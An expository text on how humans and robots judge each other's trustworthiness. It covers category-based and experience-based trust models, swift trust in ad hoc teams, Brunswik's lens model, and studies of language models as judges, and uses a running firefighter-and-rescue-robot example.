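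Signals that take little effort to send can remain credible despite some dishonesty if people find out about it. Rosenstock imagines a shopper who finds that a bag of rice marked 5 kilograms holds only 2. The shopper stops trusting that vendor but still believes other labels, because most are accurate and anyone with a scale can check. The firefighter can treat most of the robot's messages in the same way. If it tells her that a corridor is clear and she finds it blocked, she loses a minute and learns that its reports can be wrong. But she could discover that a report about a floor is wrong by falling through it, so she has reason to ask the robot to cross floors first.

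## Combining cues into a belief about a teammate

The robot has watched the firefighter clear one passage quickly. Her captain says she is the strongest person on the shift, but her helmet has a trainee's yellow band. All three cues may be genuine, and the robot has to combine them into one belief about whether she can clear this stairwell.

Falcone and colleagues distinguish three sources for such a belief. *Direct experience* is how the trustee performed in the trustor's past dealings with it. The word of others can be a *recommendation*, in which someone reports their own dealings with the trustee, or a *reputation*, which is an opinion that a group shares. *Inference* from a category uses evidence about the category in general, not about this trustee. The robot can learn from the yellow band only what trainees are generally like.

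Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues point out in *Facing Openness with Socio Cognitive Trust and Categories* that experience requires repeated dealings with the same agent. Reputation requires a network of informants, any of whom may be biased. An informant can also be too generous to be useful. If the captain praises weak firefighters almost as often as strong ones, the robot learns as little from the praise as a taxi driver learns from seeing a passenger at the hotel door once robbers wait there too.

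People can infer trustworthiness even in a complete stranger. They board a bus knowing only that the driver is in the driver's seat, and they rely on waiters and police officers in strange towns in the same way. Falcone and colleagues modelled this kind of reasoning and added direct experience and knowledge of the surroundings. Their simulated agents don't ask one another for opinions, so the model leaves out cues such as the captain's praise.

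### Matching a task to a category

In the model, a task is a list of minimum levels on a scale from 0 to 100. A dental operation, for example, requires the abilities of manual skill, expertise and problem solving at 80, and training in dentistry at 99. It also requires the dispositions of availability, caution and attention at 90. A category is a list of ranges. Every trustee belongs to one of ten professional categories (low-skilled and high-skilled versions of five medical professions) and one of six dispositional categories, such as careful or impulsive. Falcone and colleagues invented the numbers to show how the method works.

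The trustor compares each requirement r with the bottom ℓ and the top u of the category's range:

- If r is below ℓ, the score is 1, because every member meets the requirement.
- If r is above u, the score is 0, because no member does.
- If r lies within the range, the score is (u − r) / (u − ℓ).

The fraction is the share of the category's range that lies above the requirement. If the category's members are spread evenly over that range, the fraction is also the probability that a randomly chosen member meets the requirement. The table applies the rule to the four abilities in the dental operation.

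| Requirement | Low-skilled dentist | High-skilled dentist | High-skilled surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual skill, 80 | 40–60: 0 | 80–100: 1 | 85–100: 1 |
| Dentistry, 99 | 99–100: 1 | 99–100: 1 | Missing |
| Expertise, 80 | 40–90: 0.2 | 80–100: 1 | 80–100: 1 |
| Problem solving, 80 | 60–80: 0 | 80–100: 1 | 90–100: 1 |
| Average of the scores present | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After the penalty | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

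The surgeon's category has no range for dentistry. The trustor leaves a missing requirement out of the average and multiplies the average by 1 / (1 + m), where m is the number of missing requirements, so one missing requirement halves the score. The printed algorithm goes through all seven of the task's requirements, so the three dispositions also count as missing from every profession. This lowers the final scores to 0.075, 0.25 and 0.2 but doesn't change their order.

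In both versions, a surgeon with no training in dentistry ranks above a low-skilled dentist. The penalty is the same whichever requirement is missing, even if that requirement defines the job. A dentist who falls slightly short on skill also receives the same penalty as one who falls far short.

The simulation scores the trustees' actual work more leniently than the matching function does, giving partial credit to a trustee who falls short. The printed formula divides the requirement by the skill, which would give weaker trustees higher scores, so presumably the skill should be divided by the requirement. With that correction, a low-skilled dentist in the middle of each range would score about 0.83 on the four abilities, while the surgeon would still score 0.5. The matching function ranks the surgeon higher, which is the wrong order by the simulation's own standard. This matters little while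 high-skilled dentists are available, because the trustor prefers them to both.

### From the teammate's cues to a degree of trust

The trustor next assigns the teammate to categories, using fixed rules that link each cue to one category. For example, a rule links the yellow band to trainees. The trustor then adds up the scores of the teammate's professional and dispositional categories, and considers the teammate further only if the sum reaches a threshold.

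Careful people have caution between 80 and 100, attention between 90 and 100, and availability between 40 and 60. These ranges score 0.5, 1 and 0 against requirements of 90, an average of 0.5. Impulsive people score 0 on all three. If the trustor scores abilities and dispositions separately and adds the results, a careful high-skilled dentist gets 1.5, an impulsive high-skilled one gets 1.0, and a careful low-skilled one gets 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 would rule out every low-skilled dentist, even the careful ones.

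For those who remain, the trustor merges its evidence in a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network of concepts joined by weighted links. In the version that uses all the evidence, the designers' weights amount to

trust = f(experience + abilities + 0.5 × dispositions + 0.5 × surroundings).

The function f compresses the sum to between −1 and 1 without changing the candidates' ranking. The trustor delegates the task to the candidate with the highest result. The sum is 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.25 for a careful, high-skilled dentist whom the trustor has never met, in neutral surroundings. If the map counts the worst surroundings as −1, the sum for the same dentist in a badly equipped clinic is only 0.75.

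Falcone and colleagues value the map because people can read its weights and see why it favours one candidate. But a result of 0 can mean either that the trustor has no information or that its good and bad evidence cancel out. The robot should find out more about the firefighter if it has no information, but if the evidence conflicts, it should work out which evidence matters for the stairwell.

The fixed weights also mean that the category never loses influence. Experience enters the sum as an average of past results, so fifty results count no more than one. Suppose a dentist whose badge marks him as low-skilled has a perfect record, while one whose badge marks her as high-skilled averages 0.4. If their dispositions and surroundings are equal, experience and category add up to 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 for him and 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 for her. The trustor would keep choosing her however long the records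 grew. This couldn't happen in the simulation, because every trustee's skills lay within the ranges of its category.

### What the simulation found

Falcone and colleagues gave their simulated trustors a choice of 100 trustees, of whom at least 30 had the right specialism for the task. In each of 200 rounds, a trustor delegated a task and received a score equal to the trustee's performance divided by the best performance available in that population. A score of 1 means that the trustor chose the best trustee. They repeated the simulation 30 times for each setting, and the table gives the average scores for the dental operation. The last three columns give the scores when the surroundings could change a result by up to 5, 10 or 20 percent in either direction.

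| Evidence the trustor used | No influence | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Own past results | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Category | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Category and surroundings | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Category and past results | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The trustor that used only statistics on past results had to try all 100 trustees before settling on the best one. Adding categories cut this learning period to about 25 rounds, because the trustor tried only suitable dentists. The trustor that relied on category alone chose a good dentist from the start but never found out which was best.

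Most of the gap between 0.76 and 0.98 comes from the length of the experiment. A trustor that scores about 0.52 for 100 rounds and 1 for the next 100 averages 0.76, which is what the statistical trustor scored. Over 2,000 rounds, the statistical trustor would average about 0.98, while a trustor using only categories would stay at 0.86. The statistical trustor would overtake it after about 335 rounds. Categories therefore matter most when a trustor deals with each teammate only a few times, as rescue teams from different towns may do.

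Using more evidence did not always help. When the surroundings could change results by 5 percent, the trustor that used all three kinds of evidence scored 0.93, while the one that ignored the surroundings scored 0.97. Falcone and colleagues explain that the fixed weight gave the surroundings too much influence. When the surroundings could change results by 20 percent, they mattered enough to justify the weight, and the trustor that used all three kinds of evidence did best.

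Categories also helped less when the task did not call for one particular profession. For treating an infection, which required no specialism, random choice already scored 0.68. The category trustor scored 0.92, and adding experience did not improve this. For treating cancer, which required training in both oncology and radiotherapy, no category matched fully, and the trustors that used experience took about twice as long to learn.

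These results assume that cues are truthful and that the trustor knows every category and its range of skills in advance. The designers described tasks and professions using the same list of features, so a badge was bound to be informative about the work. In the condition without outside influence, a trustee also performed a given task equally well every time, which let the statistical trustor judge it from one attempt. A firefighter who clears one passage quickly may be slower at the next, so the robot would need to watch several attempts to learn as much about her.

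### When a category becomes a prejudice

A profession is evidence of skill because people have to train for it. Sex, age and religion are just as easy to observe but have no such link to the task. Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues call these *crosscutting* cues in *Reasoning with Categories for Trusting Strangers*. They built trustors that learn from past results whether such cues predict good work, and they use this learning to explain how people form prejudices, such as the belief that young or religious people are better at some job.

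In their simulated world, the prejudices are true. The requirements for treating chickenpox include being female, those for treating appendicitis include being male, and meeting them improves the outcome. The trustors cannot see these two requirements, so they have to learn the pattern from results. A trustor that learned to prefer women for chickenpox would score higher, but only because the designers had made women better at treating it. The simulation can test whether a trustor finds a pattern that exists, but it cannot show how often such differences occur in the real world.

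Outside a simulation, the same learning method can attribute a pattern to the wrong cause. Suppose a captain sends older firefighters to recent buildings and younger ones to old buildings with collapsed floors. The younger ones will fail more often even if they are equally capable. A robot that compares success rates by age will learn to distrust young firefighters.

One safeguard is to judge only strangers by their category. Venanzi and colleagues describe a method by Burnett, Norman and Sycara that groups past partners by results and learns which visible features go with each group. The trustor uses these stereotypes until its first dealing with an agent, then switches to the average of that agent's own results. This limits how long a prejudice can last, but a stranger rejected because of a stereotype never gets a first dealing.

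The switch is also abrupt. If a category suggests a success rate of 0.8 and the agent fails once, the estimate falls to 0. A common statistical remedy is to treat the category as if it were a small number k of earlier results. With a category average m and n real results, of which s were successes, the estimate is

(km + s) / (k + n).

Let m be 0.8 and k be 4. One failure then lowers the estimate to 3.2/5 = 0.64. After 20 results, 8 of them successes, the estimate is 11.2/24, or about 0.47, close to the agent's observed success rate of 0.4. The category strongly influences the estimate at the first meeting but has little effect by the twentieth. The starting value of 0.8 still has to be justified, because its shrinking influence doesn't make it fair.

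### Learning from successes and failures

A trustor does not need categories if it knows how difficult each task was. Research on trust between people and robots includes many models of this kind, some for predicting people's trust and others for computing a robot's trust. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews both.

In *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021) rate each capability from 0 to 1 and describe each task by the levels it requires. The trustor believes that the trustee's level lies between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, with every value in between equally likely. It knows nothing about a stranger, so it starts with bounds of 0 and 1. A robot calculates its trust that the trustee meets a requirement r by scoring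 r against these bounds, using the same rule that Falcone and colleagues use to match tasks to categories.

Falcone and colleagues take the bounds from the trustee's category, while Azevedo-Sa and colleagues learn them from the trustee's record. A trustor could therefore combine the two methods by starting with the category's bounds and adjusting them as results come in.

The update rule depends on how the result compares with the current bounds:

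- After a success, if r is above u, raise u to r. Otherwise, if r is above ℓ, raise ℓ to r.
- After a failure, if r is below ℓ, lower ℓ to r. Otherwise, if r is below u, lower u to r.

Any other result leaves the bounds unchanged. For example, the robot learns nothing when the firefighter succeeds at a task easier than one she has already done. The invented record below shows how its belief about her strength changes.

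| Event | ℓ | u | Trust for a beam that requires 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Moves rubble that requires 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Fails at a beam that requires 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Moves a door that requires 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Drops a plank that requires 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Lifts a beam that requires 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

The rule sensibly lowers certainty after a surprise, but the last two rows show that it cannot distinguish a slip from a lack of strength. One dropped plank more than halves the robot's trust. If the teammate then lifts a beam much heavier than the one in question, trust rises only to 0.38, because a surprising success raises the upper bound and leaves the lower one unchanged.

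Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also give a method for robots that keep longer records. The robot calculates the teammate's success rate at each kind of task and chooses the bounds that bring the formula's results closest to those rates. Suppose the firefighter succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts at tasks requiring 0.4 and in 3 of 10 at tasks requiring 0.7. Bounds of 0.35 and 0.85 fit exactly, since (0.85 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.9 and (0.85 − 0.7)/0.5 = 0.3. Under this method, a dropped plank slightly lowers one success rate instead of resetting a bound.

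When a task requires several capabilities, the model multiplies the trust values for each, whereas Falcone and colleagues average them. For example, the low-skilled dentist's scores of 0, 1, 0.2 and 0 average 0.3, but their product is 0. Multiplying suits an operation in which training can't make up for clumsy hands.

But the product also depends on how finely the designer divides the capabilities. If a task requires a level of 0.5 in one capability, the robot trusts a stranger at 0.5. If the designer splits that capability into five, each required at 0.5, trust falls to 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) recommends merging capabilities that overlap, such as sensing and identification.

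A failure at a task with several requirements is also hard to interpret. Suppose that clearing a passage requires strength of 0.5 and knowledge of the building of 0.9, and the firefighter fails only because she doesn't know the building. The simple update rule lowers the upper bound for each capability to the level the task requires. The robot will then conclude that she has no chance of moving a beam that requires strength of 0.6, although she never showed any lack of strength. It can correct this only by seeing her do other tasks that separate the two capabilities.

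Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested whether a version of the model could predict people's trust. This version replaces the robot's sharp cut-off with a gradual curve, so trust rises smoothly as capability overtakes the requirement. They asked 284 people online to rate how much sensing and processing ability a self-driving car would need for four driving tasks. Participants then watched short videos of a simulated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and rated their trust in it to do the fourth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.196 on average, compared with 0.220 for a model that judged tasks similar from their descriptions and 0.280 for one that did not distinguish between tasks.

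An error of 0.196 is slightly more than one step on the seven-point scale that participants used. The experiment shows that people transfer trust between tasks roughly as the model predicts, but it doesn't show that their trust was correct. To study a robot's trust in a teammate, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues used simulations, in which estimates of the teammate's capabilities became more accurate as the robot observed more tasks. They suggest that the same scales could represent honesty or benevolence. For honesty, this would require ranking tasks by how much honesty they demand and assuming that someone who passes a hard test will pass the easier ones. A person who would never steal but often tells small lies doesn't fit that assumption.

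Ali and colleagues modelled only capability and used the model to divide work between one simulated person and one robot. Each task has a reward for success, and using each agent has a cost. If rescuing some equipment is worth 10, a firefighter whom the robot trusts at 0.9 and who costs 4 brings an expected 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. If the robot trusts itself at 0.6 and costs 0.5, it brings 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 and should take the job, even though the firefighter is more likely to succeed. In simulations, this method earned the team more reward than random allocation and more than an existing method that gives each task to the capable agent who can finish it fastest. This was true both when the robot knew nothing about the person's capabilities and after it had learned them.

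### Teams with no shared history

Emergency teams often consist of people and machines that have never worked together, so they have to cooperate before they have any results to learn from. To do this, they rely on a provisional trust that researchers call *swift trust*. The idea comes from work on temporary groups that the organisational researchers Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer published in 1996.

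*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence that swift trust relies on. *Imported information* is what people already believe when they join a team, such as stereotypes about an occupation or confidence in whoever certified a teammate. *Surface cues* are what they notice on first meeting, such as a robot's size and speed. The setting and a person's general readiness to trust also matter. In Falcone and colleagues' terms, swift trust draws on inference and the word of others, but not on experience.

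Milivojevic and colleagues invited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter to search a large room in Bristol for imaginary gas leaks, with two small wheeled robots. Participants scanned ten codes. Five marked undamaged pipes and were worth one point each. The other five marked damaged pipes and were worth five points, but only if the participant called a robot over to help. Two experimenters secretly drove the robots. For half the participants, the robots stopped answering calls for three minutes in the middle of the search, and the tablet displayed "Robot is unavailable".

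Before the search, the participants had little to judge the robots by. One said the robots were "just some toys", while another thought they looked like well-made Mars rovers and trusted their engineers. A third reasoned that the university wouldn't have brought a machine that might fail. None of this was evidence of how the robots would perform on this task, and the opposite impressions couldn't both be accurate.

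After the search, participants whose robots had gone silent reported significantly less trust than the others. They sent the robots about 35 messages on average, compared with about 12 in the other group. Some said their trust recovered once the robots responded again, though one said it returned to only half its earlier level. Another first assumed a signal fault and began to wonder about the robots' integrity only after the third or fourth refusal.

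Participants also saw differences between the robots that hardly existed. One thought the blue robot moved at almost half the speed of the red one, though they had identical hardware and drove at about the same speed. Participants in both groups still did more joint tasks with the blue robot, apparently because it set off in the same direction as they did and was usually closer. How often people called a robot would therefore have been a poor measure of their trust in it, since its position also affected their choice.

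The study, with 22 participants, was too small to show how much each early impression contributed. It suggests that swift trust is easily lost when a teammate stops responding without explanation. The firefighter and the robot are in the same position if they met ten minutes ago. The robot bases its first estimate of her on her helmet and her captain, and she has no more information about the robot.

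### Language models as judges of people

A language model can also judge whether someone deserves trust, for example when it assesses a loan application. It learns its associations between cues and qualities in training, rather than from a table of categories and an updating rule that someone supplies. Designers cannot read these associations directly, the way they can read the weights in a fuzzy cognitive map, so researchers have to infer them by varying the description of a person and observing how the model's decision changes.

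Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover measured how far language models' decisions about a person depended on that person's competence, benevolence, integrity and demographic details. They varied these characteristics in 43,200 simulated experiments, using five models and five scenarios. They published the study in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, and Hebrew University announced it in *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People*.

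In most cases, the three components of trustworthiness strongly predicted how much the models trusted the person, much as they do when people judge one another. But the models differed, and in some cases neither trustworthiness nor demographic details predicted much. In others, the crosscutting cues that Venanzi and colleagues describe (here age, religion or gender) also affected the decision, especially in financial scenarios. Dover concludes of the models that "we shouldn't assume they see people the way we do".

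The simulated people had no hidden properties beyond what the researchers wrote about them, so the study shows which cues the models used but not whether their judgements were accurate. The models also had an easier problem than the rescue robot has, because a written scenario can describe a person's integrity, whereas the robot sees only that the firefighter hasn't answered its last two messages.

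A model's own report of how trusting it is poorly predicts how it will treat people. Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, gave 19 models a questionnaire designed for people, and all of them scored as highly trusting. Plebe attributes this partly to training that makes models agreeable. But the models differed widely in simulations where they had to decide whether to entrust something to another person. GPT-4o-mini's decisions changed in response to cues of competence, while Llama-2-7B delegated at a steady rate, largely regardless of them.

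Both models date from 2023 or 2024, so these results are a poor guide to how current models judge people. The gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour is a reason to test any model on the decisions it will make. A lender could submit the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's age. If the model approves one version and rejects the other, and the result holds when the lender repeats the test, the model is using age as a cue, even if its answers about its own fairness suggest otherwise.

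## Measuring how accurately cues are read

The robot has now estimated whether the firefighter can clear the stairwell, and she has judged whether to believe its report about the floor. Either judgement may be wrong even if every cue was genuine. One correct judgement doesn't show that someone reads cues well, because a careless judge is sometimes lucky. To measure that skill, a researcher has to compare many judgements with the facts and find out where the errors come from.

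Researchers usually use the psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model* to measure how accurately a judge reads cues. In this model, the cues lie between a hidden property and the judgement of it, like a lens through which the judge looks at the property. *Cue relevance*, which psychologists also call validity, is how strongly a cue correlates with the property. *Cue utilisation* is how much weight the judge gives the cue. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes may conclude that the person is extraverted. If talkativeness is good evidence of extraversion and clothing is poor evidence, an accurate judge will rely mainly on talkativeness.

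### Four ways to misjudge a machine

In 1995 the psychologist David Funder set out four requirements for judging someone's personality accurately. A cue must be relevant and available, and the judge must detect it and use it correctly. In *Towards Warranted Trust*, Schlicker and Langer (2021) applied these requirements and Brunswik's lens model to machines, with the trustor as the judge. Schlicker and colleagues developed the result into the *Trustworthiness Assessment Model*.

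A human-like face or voice is an irrelevant cue to trustworthiness, because any developer can add one, whatever the system's abilities. Yet such features tend to raise people's trust. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns developers against such "prominent irrelevant" cues.

The quality of a system's training data is relevant but often unavailable to users. Its record of right and wrong answers can also be unavailable if nobody tells them which answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard reasoning questions with an assistant that had been either always right or always wrong. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, people followed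 the reliable one 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent.

Detection fails when, for example, a developer publishes details of the training data behind a faint hyperlink that users overlook. What people detect also depends on what they care about. Users who worry about privacy may read the terms of service that others accept unread. The length of an answer may also matter. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people who had received a wrong answer from a language model had a 54 percent chance of answering correctly if the model's answer was of medium length, against 25 percent if it was short and 31 percent if it was long. This may be because a short answer contains too few clues to the mistake, while a long one makes them hard to find.

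Errors are relevant cues, but users often weight them wrongly. People penalise early errors more heavily than later ones, and lay people are swayed more by a few experiences of their own than by large-scale tests. If a system is right 95 percent of the time, about 2 percent of new users will see it fail at least twice in their first five attempts, and they may give up on it for good. Giving up is reasonable if their tasks differ from those in the tests, but otherwise five attempts should hardly change their minds.

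### The lens model equation

Finding out which of these failures matters most requires numbers. Suppose a firefighter rates the reliability of many robots, and a researcher then tests how reliable each one is. The researcher also records the cues she had, such as each robot's past results and the wording of its reports. From these the researcher calculates two weighted sums of the same cues, one that best predicts the robots' reliability and one that best predicts her ratings. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives the equation that connects them:

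rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Accuracy | Correlation between the judgements and the hidden property |
| Rₑ | Predictability | How closely the property follows its best weighted sum of the cues |
| Rₛ | Consistency | How closely the judgements follow the judge's own weighted sum |
| G | Matching | Correlation between the two weighted sums, which is 1 if the judge weights the cues as they deserve |
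| C | Unmodelled agreement | Correlation between the parts of the property and the judgements that the sums leave unexplained |

In an invented example, the cues predict reliability at 0.8, the firefighter is consistent at 0.9, and there is no unmodelled agreement. Her accuracy is 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if her weights match perfectly, but 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 if the match is only 0.5.

If her accuracy is 0.72, teaching her to weigh the cues differently would not help. Weighing them with perfect consistency would raise her accuracy only to 0.80, so the designer should look for better cues, such as the results of load tests on floors the robot has called safe. If her accuracy is 0.36, even cues that predicted reliability perfectly would, by themselves, raise it only to 0.45, whereas correcting the weights would double it to 0.72. The designer should therefore teach her which cues matter or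 make the misleading ones less prominent.

An example with two cues shows what half-matched weights look like. Suppose a robot's past results and the decisiveness of its wording are unrelated and measured on the same scale. Past results should get a weight of 0.8 and wording a weight of zero, but the firefighter gives them 0.45 and 0.78. She uses the right cue but relies more on the wrong one. Her consistency is √(0.45² + 0.78²), or about 0.9, and her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. If the manufacturer made every robot word its reports in the same way, and she changed nothing else, her accuracy would rise to about 0.57 without training.

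The term C covers what the researcher left out of the list of cues, such as the sound of a failing motor, which the firefighter may hear. If C were 0.5 in the invented example, it would add 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.44, or about 0.13, to her accuracy. A designer who replaced her with a formula based on the listed cues would lose that contribution.

Even a trustor who reads every cue correctly can't be more accurate than the cues allow. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an *accurate* assessment, which matches the system's actual trustworthiness, from a *justified* one, which makes proper use of the cues the trustor had. If a floor collapses from hidden corrosion after every cue suggested it was sound, the firefighter's trust in the report was justified but inaccurate. Because she didn't misread the cues, blaming her wouldn't prevent another such accident, but adding a sensor that detects corrosion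 might.

Even when the correlation is high, she may trust the robots too much. Suppose three robots are right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, and she rates them at 80, 90 and 100. The correlation is 1, yet she overrates each robot by 20 points. That may not matter if she only has to choose the best of the three, but it matters a great deal if she has to decide whether to step onto the floor. So the researcher has to check the level of her ratings as well as their order.

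Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) pools about fifty years of lens-model studies, covering 249 sets of judgement tasks from 86 papers. It finds that people's judgements were fairly accurate on average, with similar performance in noisy and predictable environments. An earlier version of the paper (2007) also reports that feedback about the task itself helped people learn such tasks most. For the firefighter, this could mean being told that past results predict a robot's reliability and that decisive wording doesn't, instead of only hearing which of her ratings were wrong.

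### Language models as judges

A low weight in the equation doesn't show whether the judge overlooked the cue or saw it and disregarded it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, distinguished these cases in 13 language models. In one test, they gave each model conflicting claims from two sources with different track records. They asked which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which claim the model supported. Then they swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5 percent of the time, but the swap didn't change how often it chose each claim. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and its choices reversed completely.

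Showing Qwen3.8-27B the track records more clearly would probably not help much, because it already recognises the better one. In two Qwen models of this size, adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence raised the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 percentage points over presenting the same facts in an organised record. Following the better record is sensible when all else is equal, but Zhang and colleagues set no right answer for these choices, so their figures measure utilisation rather than accuracy.

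Laubrock also measured accuracy, by having six families of language models judge whether a person or an AI had written German texts of known origin. For a set of 300 short chat messages, a weighted sum of measurable features, such as word length and sentence length, predicted the author at 0.56, or at 0.40 for messages not used to set the weights. Most of the models that had been through *post-training*, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant, weighted these cues backwards, and matching was between −0.49 and −0.61 in four of them. Several took long words as a sign of AI, for example, although the human messages contained more of them. When matching is negative, making a model's judgments more consistent lowers its accuracy.

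The models also judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, which is closer to judging a person's honesty. After post-training, all the models that Laubrock analysed with the lens model treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail barely correlated with whether a review was genuine (0.03). They ignored the rate of first-person pronouns, which was the best single cue (−0.33). Matching fell from 0.83 to 0.26 in one model after post-training but rose from 0.17 to 0.53 in another, so post-training doesn't consistently change how well a model weights such cues.

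When a machine reads the cues, a researcher can examine its internal states as well as its answers. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the models' internal states to separate genuine reviews from fake ones. The probes scored from 2.5 to 3.0 on a scale where 0 is guessing, while the models' answers scored between 0 and 0.86. The internal states therefore held information that had little effect on the answers. The probes' scores show that the text contained enough evidence for a much better answer, although, as Laubrock points out, they can't prove that a model ever uses this information.

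Correcting the weights for one kind of case can make them worse for another. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data, the model became more accurate on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its accuracy on the chat messages fell below chance. The features that indicate AI writing in news suggest the wrong answer in chats. A rescue robot that learned in daytime drills that slow replies mean reluctance could make a similar mistake in a noisy building, where a slow reply may mean only that nobody heard the robot.

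A judge can also follow cues too closely. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares survey participants with language models that answered for them using a list of personal attributes. People's answers depended partly on those attributes and partly on individual factors that the list couldn't capture. The models missed those individual factors and gave too much weight to attributes related in meaning to the question. Accuracy alone can hide this fault, because greater consistency raises accuracy in the lens model equation. A researcher can detect it by comparing Rₛ with Rₑ. For example, a robot relies too heavily on a firefighter's rank and age if its predictions follow them far more closely than firefighters' conduct does.

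### When one person's judgement is another's cue

Few people test a system themselves. The second level of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model describes how assessments pass from one person to another. *Primary* cues come directly from the system, while *secondary* cues come from someone else's assessment of it. For example, a developer tests the rescue robot and publishes an accuracy figure. A certifier reads the figure, runs further tests and issues a label, which persuades a fire service to buy the robot. The firefighter has seen neither the figure nor the label, but a colleague tells her the robot is good.

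Each assessment saves the next person work, but it can leave out what that person most needs to know. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 floors are unsafe. A robot that calls every floor safe is right 98 percent of the time but misses every unsafe floor. If the developer publishes only the accuracy figure, the certifier can't detect those misses from it.

Secondary cues can mislead for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues cite the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of deliberate deception, and a coworker's uninformed opinion as an example of an honest mistake. A company may also have to keep some results confidential. Even an accurate assessment can mislead someone who adopts it, because people require different things of a system. A label reading "trustworthy AI" may reflect a certifier's requirements for use in houses, while the firefighter needs a robot for factories.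 Schlicker and colleagues recommend printing a summary of the standards alongside such a label.

A hypothetical example shows how errors accumulate. Suppose the certifier's ratings correlate at 0.72 with the robots' true reliability, the fire service's opinions correlate at 0.8 with the certifier's ratings, and the firefighter's opinions correlate at 0.8 with the fire service's. If each party relies only on the one before and adds unrelated errors, the firefighter's accuracy is 0.72 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.46. She has interpreted the service's opinion fairly well, but her own opinion also contains the errors made by the service and the certifier. To judge the robot properly, she would also have to judge how reliable those two sources are.

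Someone judging a robot teammate can easily mistake repetition for confirmation. If ten colleagues praise the robot because they all saw the same label, their praise adds little evidence beyond the label itself. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models account for this by varying whether reports rested on independent evidence. This shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, but those of Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol by less than one. GPT-6 Sol may have followed the sources' track records so closely that nothing else could affect its choices.

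Information also goes back to the developer. A user's bug report may lead the developer to change the robot, and the certifier's label then describes the old version. A label can also become outdated when the surroundings change, as when a virus mutates and a system trained on the old strain detects it less well. Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving cues such as performance figures an expiry date.

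### The virtual doctor study

In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues used the model to study how people judge a *virtual doctor*, a medical agent that runs on a language model. They held 51 interviews with 65 participants. Some had no trust in virtual doctors, some trusted them completely, and many would trust them only under certain conditions.

The researchers say these differences arose because participants had different standards and lay theories, compared the virtual doctor with different benchmarks, weighed the risks and benefits differently, and found and used cues in different ways. Because their standards differed, the wide range of opinions doesn't show that anyone misread the cues.

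The involvement of third parties in developing and testing the system also strongly influenced participants' assessments, which supports the model's claim that people rely heavily on secondary cues. However, the interviews captured only the cues people could report, and Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge in presenting the model that trustors may not know which cues they used. The interviews were also not designed to measure how accurate the assessments were. To measure this, the researchers could ask patients to rate a range of virtual doctors whose rates of correct diagnosis were already known, and then apply the lens model equation.

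### Properties that nobody can measure directly

Calculating accuracy, predictability and matching requires a separate measure of the hidden property, which psychologists call the *criterion*. For diagnoses or floor reports, a researcher can get one by testing the system, though only on a sample of cases. Hardly any such measure exists for benevolence and integrity, as the supermarket study found. Without one, the researcher can still calculate a judge's consistency and weights. These could show, for example, that the robot treats slow replies as a sign of ill will, but not whether it is right to do so.

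Schlicker and colleagues point out that people can't observe intelligence directly either, but still define it, refine the definition and measure it more or less reliably with tests. A test of benevolence would be harder to build, because people can choose to act kindly during a test but can't simply choose to solve difficult reasoning problems.

Researchers can use a substitute for true benevolence, such as ratings of the firefighter and her crewmates by people who have worked with them for years. Suppose these ratings correlate at 0.6 with the crew members' true benevolence, and the robot's judgements correlate with true benevolence at 0.72. If the errors in the ratings and the judgements are unrelated, the two will correlate at only 0.72 × 0.6, or about 0.43. The robot would seem much less accurate than it is because the ratings are a poor measure of benevolence.

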